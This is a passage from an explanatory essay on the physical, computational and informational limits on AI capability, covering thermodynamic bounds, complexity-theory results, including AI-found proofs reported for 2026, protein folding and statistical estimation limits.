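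Cooling seems to offer an easier escape, because Landauer's bound is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin the cost of erasing a bit is a hundredth of what it is at 300. But a refrigerator then has to pump the heat from the cold chip to the warm room, and the second law sets a minimum price for that too. Even a perfect refrigerator brings the total to

*kT*c ln 2 × *T*h/*T*c = *kT*h ln 2,

which is the cost of erasing the bit in the warm room. Real refrigerators do worse. Cooling can still pay if it makes better hardware possible. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that lost only 24*kT* per junction, about 35 times Landauer's figure for one bit.

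A computer in deep space could do without the refrigerator and radiate its heat directly into space, but it would need a very large radiator. Cutting the temperature tenfold cuts the heat from each erased bit tenfold, but cuts the heat each square metre can radiate ten-thousandfold. Erasing bits at the same rate would therefore need a thousand times the radiator area.

### Speed and storage in a kilogram of matter

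Quantum mechanics also limits how fast anything can change. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy can pass through at most

2*E*/(πħ)

fully distinguishable states a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Each part of a quantum state oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy, and the state as a whole changes only as these parts drift out of step. With little energy they drift slowly.

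Lloyd used this to calculate how fast one kilogram of matter in one litre could compute. If every change of state is one operation and all of the mass counts as energy, the kilogram has *E* = *mc*² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the energy among more processors does not change the total rate, because each one runs more slowly. Lloyd also estimated the maximum entropy of the same energy in a litre, which gives a storage limit of about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

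This laptop is impractical. To use all its memory, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at over 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one in ten billion operations produced an error, removing the errors would mean passing 4 × 10²⁶ watts through its surface, slightly more than the output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd's estimate is lower, at 10⁴⁰ operations a second, but that is still about seven billion billion times the rating of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site.

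The Bekenstein bound is a more general limit on storage. A region of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2)

bits. Physicists reached it by thinking about black holes, which have the most entropy that anything of their size can have. If an object had more, letting it collapse into a black hole would reduce the total entropy and break the second law. For Lloyd's kilogram in a litre the formula gives about 10⁴² bits, roughly a hundred billion times more than Lloyd's own estimate. Both figures are upper limits, but the Bekenstein bound is far too loose to be useful here.

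Lloyd's figure for speed has a different weakness, because it assumes that each logical operation takes the computer to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer that violates this assumption. Its position in the program is a broad wave spread over many steps. The wave has to move only about twice its own width to complete the computation, so the machine passes through about three distinguishable states however long the program is. Margolus and Levitin's theorem still holds, but it no longer limits the number of operations. Jordan concludes that a limit on computing speed needs some further assumption, such as a maximum density of bits together with the speed of light. It is not known whether such a machine could work despite noise and imperfect parts.

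The speed limit also depends on which energy we count. Lloyd's laptop gets its enormous speed from the energy in its mass, which ordinary computers do not use. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that existing quantum computers already run at the Margolus–Levitin limit if we count only the energy of the interactions that carry out each step. A better design could make them faster only with stronger interactions or something like Jordan's trick.

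### The cosmic horizon

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so signals sent over the longest distances will never arrive, however long they travel. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 or 17 billion light-years away, because the gap grows faster than the light can close it. We can see galaxies that are now up to 46 billion light-years away because their light set out long ago. A spacecraft that left now at almost the speed of light could reach only about 5% of that visible volume, and the share shrinks over time.

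A finite region can also do only a finite amount of computing. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that everything within our horizon could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Trying every possible 400-bit password would use up all of them. The estimate relies on the assumption that Jordan disputes.

### How secure the laws are

The evidence for some of these limits is stronger than for others. Experiments have tested the speed of light, the conservation of energy and the basic rules of quantum mechanics for about a century or more, and the second law for longer, so limits that follow directly from them count as fixed. The second law is statistical, so a handful of molecules can briefly violate it, but the odds of this happening in anything large enough to see are too small to matter.

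Experiments directly support Landauer's bound. Thumann and Soloveichik cite experiments on bits stored in the positions of microscopic particles, where the energy needed to erase a bit approached *kT* ln 2 as the process slowed down. However, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes a scheme in which erasure requires angular momentum instead of energy. Entropy still rises in this scheme, so the second law holds even though the minimum energy requirement does not. The review also reports that some physicists question the bound where quantum links between a memory and its surroundings become strong.

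The Bekenstein bound is less certain because it depends on how gravity and quantum mechanics fit together, and nobody has a tested theory of that. The cosmic horizon depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate as it does now. If the acceleration weakened, more galaxies would come within reach.

A superintelligence might discover new physics, but that is a weak reason to ignore all these limits, because new theories have usually kept the successful predictions of old ones. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but engineers still use Newton's equations to build bridges. A better theory is therefore most likely to change what is possible in conditions where nobody has tested the present one, such as near a black hole, though it could conceivably change more. A plan that needs a faster-than-light signal relies on a discovery for which there is no evidence, and more intelligence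 would not make that discovery likely if such signals are impossible.

### Where physics already binds

Current chips use at least 100,000 times as much energy as Landauer's bound requires. The ultimate physical limits probably won't hold AI back for decades, because electricity supplies will run short first. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If chips keep improving at their usual pace, the power needed grows about threefold a year. At that rate, the power needed for a single training run would rise from 100 megawatts to the world's entire current electricity output in a little over nine years. Growth in computation will have to slow down, or efficiency will have to improve much faster, long before any chip reaches Landauer's bound.

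But some tasks are already close to a physical limit, most clearly those limited by the speed of light. Musicians need to hear each other within a few hundredths of a second to keep time, so a band cannot play together live from opposite sides of the Earth. A driver on Earth cannot steer a Mars rover away from a rock it will hit in the next minute. On direct routes, the delay in fibre networks is within a factor of about two of the minimum for light travelling along the Earth's surface, so better engineering could only roughly halve it.

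Both physics and engineering limit heat removal. A computer twice as large in every dimension has eight times the volume producing heat, but only four times the surface through which to lose it. Spreading the parts out makes cooling easier but lengthens the signal paths, so designers cannot minimise heat and delay at the same time. Heat is already a practical problem. A Blackwell Ultra chip produces as much of it as a small electric heater, and Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes heat as a threat to the continued advance of supercomputers. Better chips cannot change the geometry, but they can still loosen this limit a great deal by producing less heat per operation.

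Rockets have much less room for improvement. The energy floor is low: putting one kilogram into low orbit takes at least 33 megajoules, about a dollar's worth of electricity. The difficulty is that a rocket has to carry its fuel, and must burn fuel to lift fuel. Its gain in speed is

Δ*v* = *v* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *v* is the speed of the exhaust and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the rocket's mass before and after the burn. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to air and gravity. Burning hydrogen with oxygen releases enough energy for an exhaust speed of about 5.2 kilometres a second, and the best engines already manage about 4.5. A perfect engine would cut the fuel needed for each kilogram that reaches orbit, counting the empty rocket as well as its cargo, from about seven kilograms to five. No amount of intelligence can get more energy out of that reaction. It could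 make rockets lighter, cheaper and easier to reuse, or choose an engine that gets its energy from a nuclear reactor or from a laser on the ground.

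## Computational limits: proved, conjectured and disproved

Faster chips can't help with a question that no program can answer, and they help very little when each extra item of input doubles the work. Some computational limits like these have been proved. Many others were conjectures that computer scientists had trusted for decades, and in October 2026 AI models disproved three of the best known.

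### Questions that no program can always answer

Turing's theorem on the halting problem has a short proof. Suppose someone wrote a perfect checker, which takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether the program would ever stop on that input. Anyone could then use the checker to write a contrary program, which takes the text of some program *P* and checks whether *P* would stop with its own text as input. If the checker reports that *P* would stop, the contrary program runs for ever. Otherwise it stops.

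When the contrary program is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker reports that it will stop, and stops if the checker reports that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

In 1953 Henry Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem: no program can always decide whether another program's output has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, suppose you could always predict whether a program prints the number 7. To find out whether a program *P* ever stops, you could write a new program that runs *P* silently and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 only if *P* stops, so your prediction would solve the halting problem. If the new program deletes the user's files instead of printing 7, the same argument rules out a perfect virus checker.

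These are fixed limits on error. A checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs, however intelligent its designer, but one that can answer "don't know" never has to be wrong. Anyone can also easily find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. A programmer who needs certainty can write in a language in which every program stops, or supply a proof that the program works.

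### Problems that provably take a long time

Other problems can be solved, but only slowly. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. In its modern form, if *g*(*n*) grows faster than *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*), where *n* is the length of the input, then some problem can be solved in about *g*(*n*) steps but not in *f*(*n*) steps.

The proof uses a contrary program with a time limit. It runs *P* on *P*'s own text for *f*(*n*) steps and, if *P* has answered yes or no by then, gives the opposite answer. No program that always finishes in *f*(*n*) steps can give all the same answers, because the two disagree about that program's own text. The factor of log *f*(*n*) covers the extra steps needed to run one program inside another.

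A computer can solve some problems in *n*³ steps but not in *n*², and for others no fixed power of *n* is enough. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess belongs to the second group when it is played on an *n* × *n* board with no rule that cuts long games short. The time needed to work out who wins from any given position grows faster than every fixed power of *n*. The theorem is about growing boards and covers all positions, including those that never arise in play, so it doesn't rule out strong play on the ordinary board. Chess programs have beaten the best human players there since the 1990s.

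A lower bound is a proof that every method needs at least a given amount of some resource. Good lower bounds are rare for everyday calculations such as multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square grids of numbers). The school method takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen found a faster one in the late 1960s, and many researchers came to expect the exponent to eventually fall to 2. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, which matches a method it had released in October. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) was more surprised that a lower bound had been proved than by the exponent's value. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but they generally use the school method because the methods with the lowest exponents have so far been faster only on impractically large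 matrices.

### VP and VNP

The permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix is a sum of products. Each product multiplies *n* entries, one from each row and no two from the same column, and the sum includes every such choice of entries. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted. For a matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

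For a 20 × 20 matrix, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, with some of the products subtracted in the determinant. A computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, so the computer can simplify the matrix row by row. The same operation can change the permanent, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut for it.

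In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. VP contains the polynomials that small algebraic circuits can compute, including the determinant. An algebraic circuit is a calculation that uses only addition, multiplication and constants, and it is small if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the number of variables. VNP also contains sums of exponentially many terms, provided that a small circuit can compute each term. The permanent is one of the hardest polynomials in VNP, so if the conjecture is true, no small circuit computes it.

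Anthropic released a proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the size bounds. For some constant *c* above zero, Anthropic's proof requires a circuit of at least

exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

steps, and OpenAI's requires exp(*c* (log *n*)^(5/4)). Both proofs end with a version of the contrary-program argument. The only exception is arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, where adding and subtracting are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

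Anthropic's bound equals *n* raised to the power *c* (log *n*)^(1/3). This exponent keeps growing with *n*, so the bound eventually, but slowly, overtakes *n*², *n*³ and every other fixed power. With natural logarithms and *c* assumed to be 1, the bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is about 500,000 steps, fewer than it takes to read the matrix's million numbers. The best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. On the same assumption, the bound passes *n*³ only when *n* is above 500 billion. The limit is fixed, but it leaves a great deal of room for better methods at any practical size. It also covers only methods that use addition and multiplication, so a program that worked with the digits of the numbers might take fewer steps.

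### P versus NP

Suppose a host has 100 possible guests and a list of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away". Each condition has three parts, at least one of which must hold. Deciding whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions is an example of 3-SAT, with the guests as variables and the conditions as clauses. Checking one guest list is quick, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists.

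P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard because every problem in NP translates into it without growing too much. If P and NP are different, no method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

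Nobody has settled whether P equals NP. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described the question as open on November 28, 2026, and no solution had been reported by early December. AI agents in a public project have been working on it since November 22. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) found that the agents had proved 457 small results in about twenty hours, none of which brought an answer any closer. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. Aaronson lowered a personal estimate of the probability that they differ from 97% to 95% after the October results, then raised it to 96% after the proofs about VP and VNP. A day later, Aaronson wrote that a proof was "not far".

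NP-hardness is therefore a conditional limit, and settling whether P equals NP might change less than people expect. If they are equal, the fast method might take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which is too many to run even for ten guests. Basu and Sabin quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who expects that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. If P and NP differ, the proof might give a bound as weak at practical sizes as the one for the permanent. Either proof would concern methods that solve every input exactly.

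### What AI models proved in October 2026

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The same month, Anthropic's model Claude found faster methods for two classic problems, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and extended them. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. An OpenAI model found another 3-SAT algorithm, and OpenAI announced its result first, on October 26. All four results in the table below have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

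| Problem | Conjecture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM: do any three of *n* numbers add up to zero? | No method takes fewer than about *n*² steps | False: *n*^1.9992 steps are enough |
| All-pairs shortest paths: what is the shortest route between every two of *n* places? | No method takes fewer than about *n*³ steps | False: *n*^2.9995 steps are enough |
| 3-SAT with *n* variables | Exponential Time Hypothesis: for some fixed ε above zero, no method takes only 2^(ε*n*) steps | False: see the bound below |
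| Unique games | Even poor approximate solutions are NP-hard to find | True |

The new bound for 3-SAT is

2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)),

where the *O* stands for an unknown constant factor. Because √(log *n*) grows faster than log log *n*, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n*, and eventually falls below ε*n* for every fixed ε. The algorithms also handle clauses of any fixed length. This refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis too, under which the time needed would approach 2^*n* as the clauses got longer.

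*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes Anthropic's version of the algorithm. It turns the formula into a network in which every two nodes share a string of bits, and adds up a product of tables over all possible strings. To avoid trying every string, it rewrites the condition that nodes agree on their strings as a sum of simpler positive and negative terms, which lets it merge groups of nodes with little computation. It then does the same to the merged network. Each extra round multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2 but squares the number of nodes needed, so the savings grow slowly. Halving the exponent takes two rounds, which would turn a network of 16 nodes into one of 65,536. Halving it again would take nearly 2 × 10¹⁹ nodes.

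Unique games are puzzles in which each variable has one of *k* values and each rule links two variables, so that for any value of one, exactly one value of the other satisfies the rule. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one variable's value and following the links to the others. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, for large enough *k*, finding a solution that satisfies even 1% of the rules is NP-hard when the best solution is only known to satisfy 99% of them.

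The proof of this conjecture strengthened many limits on approximation. One concerns splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing anything better is now known to be NP-hard. Before October that limit depended on two conjectures, but now it depends only on P and NP being different.

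### Why people believed the conjectures

Bill Gasarch, a complexity theorist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, had drafted notes on these conjectures two years earlier and published them after they were disproved. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) says that people believed all three mainly because many had looked for faster methods and failed. Gasarch had a further reason for believing that P and NP differ: a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every other problem in NP. A fast method for 3SUM would have narrower consequences.

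There were also some proofs, but only for restricted kinds of method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention a proof that 3SUM takes about *n*² steps for any method that only tests the signs of simple sums of three of the numbers. That theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which scrambles the numbers with remainders and counts triangles in a network. Similarly, someone can find the tallest person in a group by lowering a horizontal bar until it touches a head, without comparing pairs.

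Researchers had unintentionally built part of the new algorithm when they showed how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem about triangles in networks. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, but it also meant that if the triangle problem was easy, so were the problems that translate into it. Claude found a way to compute selected entries of a matrix product in less time than it would take to write down the whole product. This gave a faster solution to the triangle problem and, through the old translations, sped up dozens of other computations, including a standard way to compare the shapes of RNA molecules.

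Other methods soon followed. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura et al., 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain. The algorithm can also check whether any five numbers, or any larger odd number of them, add up to zero, a problem Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) notes that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass wrote an elementary, 18-page refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Also in November, Claude weakened another conjecture by finding a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems used in encryption (Aaronson, 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*).

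### Which hardness results survive

Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive hundreds of other limits, some of which have now been disproved. For example, the hypothesis implied that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among *n* people takes exponential time, but it does not. Other limits took more work to disprove. In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or remove at most *k* links in a network so that it splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. The hypothesis had ruled out any method whose time grows less than exponentially with *k*. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) presents one. It depends on a way to use a fast 3-SAT method without making the formulas too long.

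Other limits have lost their support but may still be true. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. One of his examples is the limit on finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of *n*, where nobody knows a method much better than comparing all the pairs.

The 3-SAT method did not speed up Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman problem. In Subset Sum, the task is to find some of *n* given numbers that add up to a target, and the best methods take roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. In the Travelling Salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest tour of *n* cities, and the best methods take roughly 2^*n* steps. Both problems translate into 3-SAT, but Computational Complexity explains that the translations need too many variables. A simple translation of the Travelling Salesman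 problem has a variable for each city in each position on the route, which makes 400 variables for 20 cities. The 3-SAT method would have to cut the exponent to a twentieth of the number of variables just to match the existing method's 2²⁰ steps.

Even a small increase in the number of variables can cancel the saving. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems that require a connected solution, such as choosing sites that form a single network. The natural translation uses about *n* log *n* variables. The new algorithm divides the exponent by only √(log *n*)/log log *n*, so the running time is worse than 2^*n*.

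Many of the old limits also survive in a slightly weaker form, though they are still conditional. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. A bound such as 2^(*n*^0.99) would refute it, but the October algorithms do not come close to that when *n* is large. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proved that limits derived from the old hypothesis generally follow from this one too, with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, the old hypothesis ruled out colouring a network of *n* points with three colours, so that no linked points match, in a time that grows less than exponentially with *n*. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out doing so in 2^(*n*^0.99) steps.

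### When the new algorithm would be faster

The speed-ups for 3SUM and shortest paths are real but tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new method for 3SUM saves a factor of *n*^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that is a saving of less than 2%. The method would halve the work only once the list reached 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers.

For 3-SAT we can work out where the new bound overtakes the old one. The best earlier method took about 1.307^*n* steps, which is the same as 2^(0.386*n*). Assume that the hidden constant in the new bound is 1, and write *L* for the base-2 logarithm of *n*. The new bound is then

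2^(*n* log₂ *L* / √*L*),

so the new method wins when log₂ *L* / √*L* is less than 0.386.

| Variables | New exponent | Old exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05*n* | 0.386*n* |
| 1 million | 0.97*n* | 0.386*n* |
| 10⁸⁰, about the number of atoms in the observable universe | 0.49*n* | 0.386*n* |
| 2⁵⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁶⁹ | 0.386*n* | 0.386*n* |

Trying every assignment takes 2^*n* steps, so between 16 and 65,536 variables the new bound is worse than brute force. It beats the earlier method only above roughly 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, and nobody could write down a formula that long.

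The actual thresholds are mostly far higher, because the hidden constant is not 1. Majdoddin reports a remark in Anthropic's paper that its bound beats even brute force only for formulas with more than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ clauses. Majdoddin calculates that Anthropic's algorithm would beat the best earlier methods above 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and a refinement by Majdoddin lowers this threshold to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). In the easier case of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the refined threshold is about 2⁴²⁰. Szeider similarly shows, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

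Majdoddin also estimates that no algorithm in a family that includes Anthropic's could gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however good its constants, so a practical version would need a new idea. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, but anyone who schedules aircraft or checks circuit designs with a 3-SAT program should keep using the same one.

### Does hardness limit an intelligent agent?

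The writer Ramez Naam has argued that computational complexity will prevent an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as they were. That is about 70% of the machine's own intelligence, so there would be no explosion.

The essayist Gwern Branwen sets out a general form of this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and considers every step questionable or false. The argument is that most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. The best agent could then solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, which would earn it only slightly more and make little difference in the long run.

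A problem's complexity class usually describes its worst cases, which may be rare. People routinely use 3-SAT programs on planning problems written as formulas with millions of clauses, because those formulas have regularities that the programs can exploit. Randomly generated formulas tend to be hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, and are much easier with fewer. Someone who wants to know whether a task is hard should therefore look up its complexity class and also try typical examples.

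Branwen's example of a good approximation is a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world. By 2007 researchers had found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company that tried to close that gap might spend far more on computing than it saved on fuel.

It may also be possible to change the problem so that a machine doesn't have to solve the original one as well as a person does. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor, and a self-driving car with poor vision can carry a laser scanner that a human driver would find distracting.

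Branwen's point about constant factors is weaker, because faster hardware barely helps with a task that really takes exponential time if an approximate answer won't do. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, but better code and special chips can make a program thousands of times faster. Branwen suggests this could double the size of problem it can handle or multiply it by ten. That holds for a method that takes *n*³ steps, where a million times the computing power allows problems 100 times as large. For the earlier 3-SAT method, in its worst case, the same increase in power allows only about 52 more variables.

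The last steps of the chain don't follow, because the size of a problem doesn't determine the value of solving it. A chess program that looks only a little further ahead than its opponent may win most of their games. A firm with slightly better forecasts can take most of a market and spend the profits on improving its forecasts further. Branwen adds that an agent can acquire more computers and that there can be many such agents. No one has shown that designing minds is NP-hard, or that its difficulty grows with the square of intelligence.

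Complexity theory therefore gives no general reason to expect AI to stay weak. Branwen quotes Aaronson's point that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems quickly, since they would only need better rules of thumb than ours. But none of this shows that any particular hard task is easy, and to find that out we have to examine the task itself.

### Quantum chemistry and AlphaFold

Quantum chemistry is a good test because physicists have known the Schrödinger equation since 1926 but can rarely solve it. One example is the band gap of a crystal, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and is fundamental to how transistors work. It follows in principle from the equation, but every electron repels every other, so a calculation cannot treat them one at a time.

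Salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms. Suppose we describe the space around them crudely, with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 in all. A full description of the electrons needs a number for every way of placing them at those points, which makes 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, which cuts the total to about 10⁵⁴, still thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

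So physicists use approximations. A fast one, called LDA, treats each electron as if the others formed a smooth cloud, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method, GW, takes time that grows with the fourth power. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons LDA takes about two years and GW about 19,000 years. In tests from 2006, even an advanced form of GW got the band gap wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. On this evidence, someone who expects a superintelligence to design materials purely by calculation has to explain which approximation it would use and why a good enough one exists.

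One method needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, but nobody has proved that every method needs so many. A quantum computer could hold the same description in about 280 quantum bits, ten for the position of each electron, though they would have to be far more reliable than today's. It would still have to find the right state, and theorists have shown that a general version of this problem is probably hard even for quantum computers. But that result is about the worst case, and the cases that occur in nature may well be easier, since real crystals settle into their usual states without a search through 10⁸⁴ possibilities.

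Proteins are the best evidence that such a shortcut can exist. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into one of an astronomical number of possible shapes. In simplified models, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard, and Naam had used protein folding as an example of exponential difficulty. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It did this without simulating the folding. It had learned from well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had measured, and it compared each new protein with related ones from other species to find which parts of the chain had evolved together.

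AlphaFold did not refute any theorem. Natural proteins have evolved to fold reliably, usually within seconds or minutes, so they were never likely to be the hardest cases. (Some do misfold, such as the prions behind mad cow disease.) AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, not the path by which it folds, and it tends to be less reliable for artificial proteins that have no natural relatives. Someone designing a protein to work as a machine also needs to know how it moves and how it will react with everything around it. Later versions predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, but biologists still test the results in the laboratory.

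Success with proteins does not guarantee success with band gaps either. Treating atoms as balls joined by springs describes much of protein folding, but a band gap depends directly on the quantum behaviour of electrons. AlphaFold also learned from measurements, while many AI models of materials learn from LDA-like calculations and inherit their errors. A model trained on enough measured band gaps might do much better. Whether any AI could calculate band gaps to within 1% is an unsolved problem, because no proved limit rules it out and the conjectures about worst cases may not apply.

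An engineer who needs a new material can also avoid the problem. A rough calculation is enough to discard most of several thousand candidates, and a slower one can narrow down the rest. The laboratory then makes and measures the few that remain. Measurement would be necessary even if the calculations were perfect, because a real sample contains impurities and nobody can calculate which ones.

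## Limits on what can be learned or predicted from observations

Some facts have to be observed because nobody can work them out from what they already know. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives an example. Suppose all you know about a person's three siblings is that the first is male and the second is female. No mind could work out the sex of the third, because you have no information about it.

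### Why thinking cannot add information

Information theory has a theorem about this. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*, on average. Its unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let *X* be the fact someone wants to know, *Y* the data about it, and *Z* anything that a person or program works out from the data. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

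*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

This is the data-processing inequality. It holds because anyone who has the data could produce *Z* themselves, so they would learn nothing more about *X* from being given *Z*.

No larger model or better design can recover information that a detector never recorded, as Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) point out in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* The Large Hadron Collider, for example, produces 40 million collisions a second, and automatic triggers have microseconds to choose which ones to keep. Adding rotated copies of galaxy pictures to a training set doesn't create evidence either. The copies may help a program learn faster, but they contain only what the originals and the laws of symmetry already implied.

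Intelligence can still make a large difference within the theorem's limit. The limit applies to everything a mind knows, including what it learned earlier from other sources. So a program that sharpens a blurred photograph of a face can fill in the eyelashes from other faces it has seen, though it may get this person's eyelashes wrong. The theorem also ignores how much computing is needed. A 1,000-digit number determines its own prime factors, but they can be very hard to find. Grosso and colleagues describe newer theories of information that count only what an observer with limited computing power can use. By that measure, thinking does create information, and a better thinker could get far more out of old data, up to the limit set by the data.

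### How many observations an answer takes

Another theorem, the Cramér–Rao bound, limits how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity *θ* from *n* independent observations. If the method is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, its variance is at least

1/(*n J*(*θ*)).

*J*, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the probabilities of the observations change when *θ* changes. For one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, *J* is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). If the coin is nearly fair, the typical error of an unbiased estimate of *p* is therefore at least about 0.5/√*n*, or half a percentage point after 10,000 tosses. The share of tosses that land heads achieves this minimum, so no other unbiased estimate can do better.

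Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time, and someone has to say which. The best method is to toss it many times and check whether the share of heads is above or below about 50.5%. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test is better than this kind of comparison.

| Tosses | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 16% |
| 27,000 | 5% |
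| 54,000 | 1% |

Anyone who sees only heads and tails and accepts a 5% risk of error needs at least about 27,000 tosses, and this applies to a superintelligence as much as to a schoolchild. An engineer who could measure the coin's shape or film how it spins might need far fewer, because each toss would supply more information. Prior knowledge also helps. Most coins are very nearly fair, so a biased method that leans towards 50% will usually beat the Cramér–Rao bound after a handful of tosses.

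More observations of the same kind don't always help. A kitchen scale that reads 5% too high will still read 5% too high after a thousand weighings. Grosso and colleagues also describe a limit in cosmology. New surveys will photograph billions of galaxies, but all of them belong to one universe, and nobody can observe a second.

### When only an experiment can separate two causes

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Many causal effects are not identifiable from passive observation. For example, health records might show that half of a population takes a certain vitamin, and that 80% of those who take it are healthy, compared with 20% of those who don't. Even unlimited records of this kind would not determine how much of the difference the vitamin causes.

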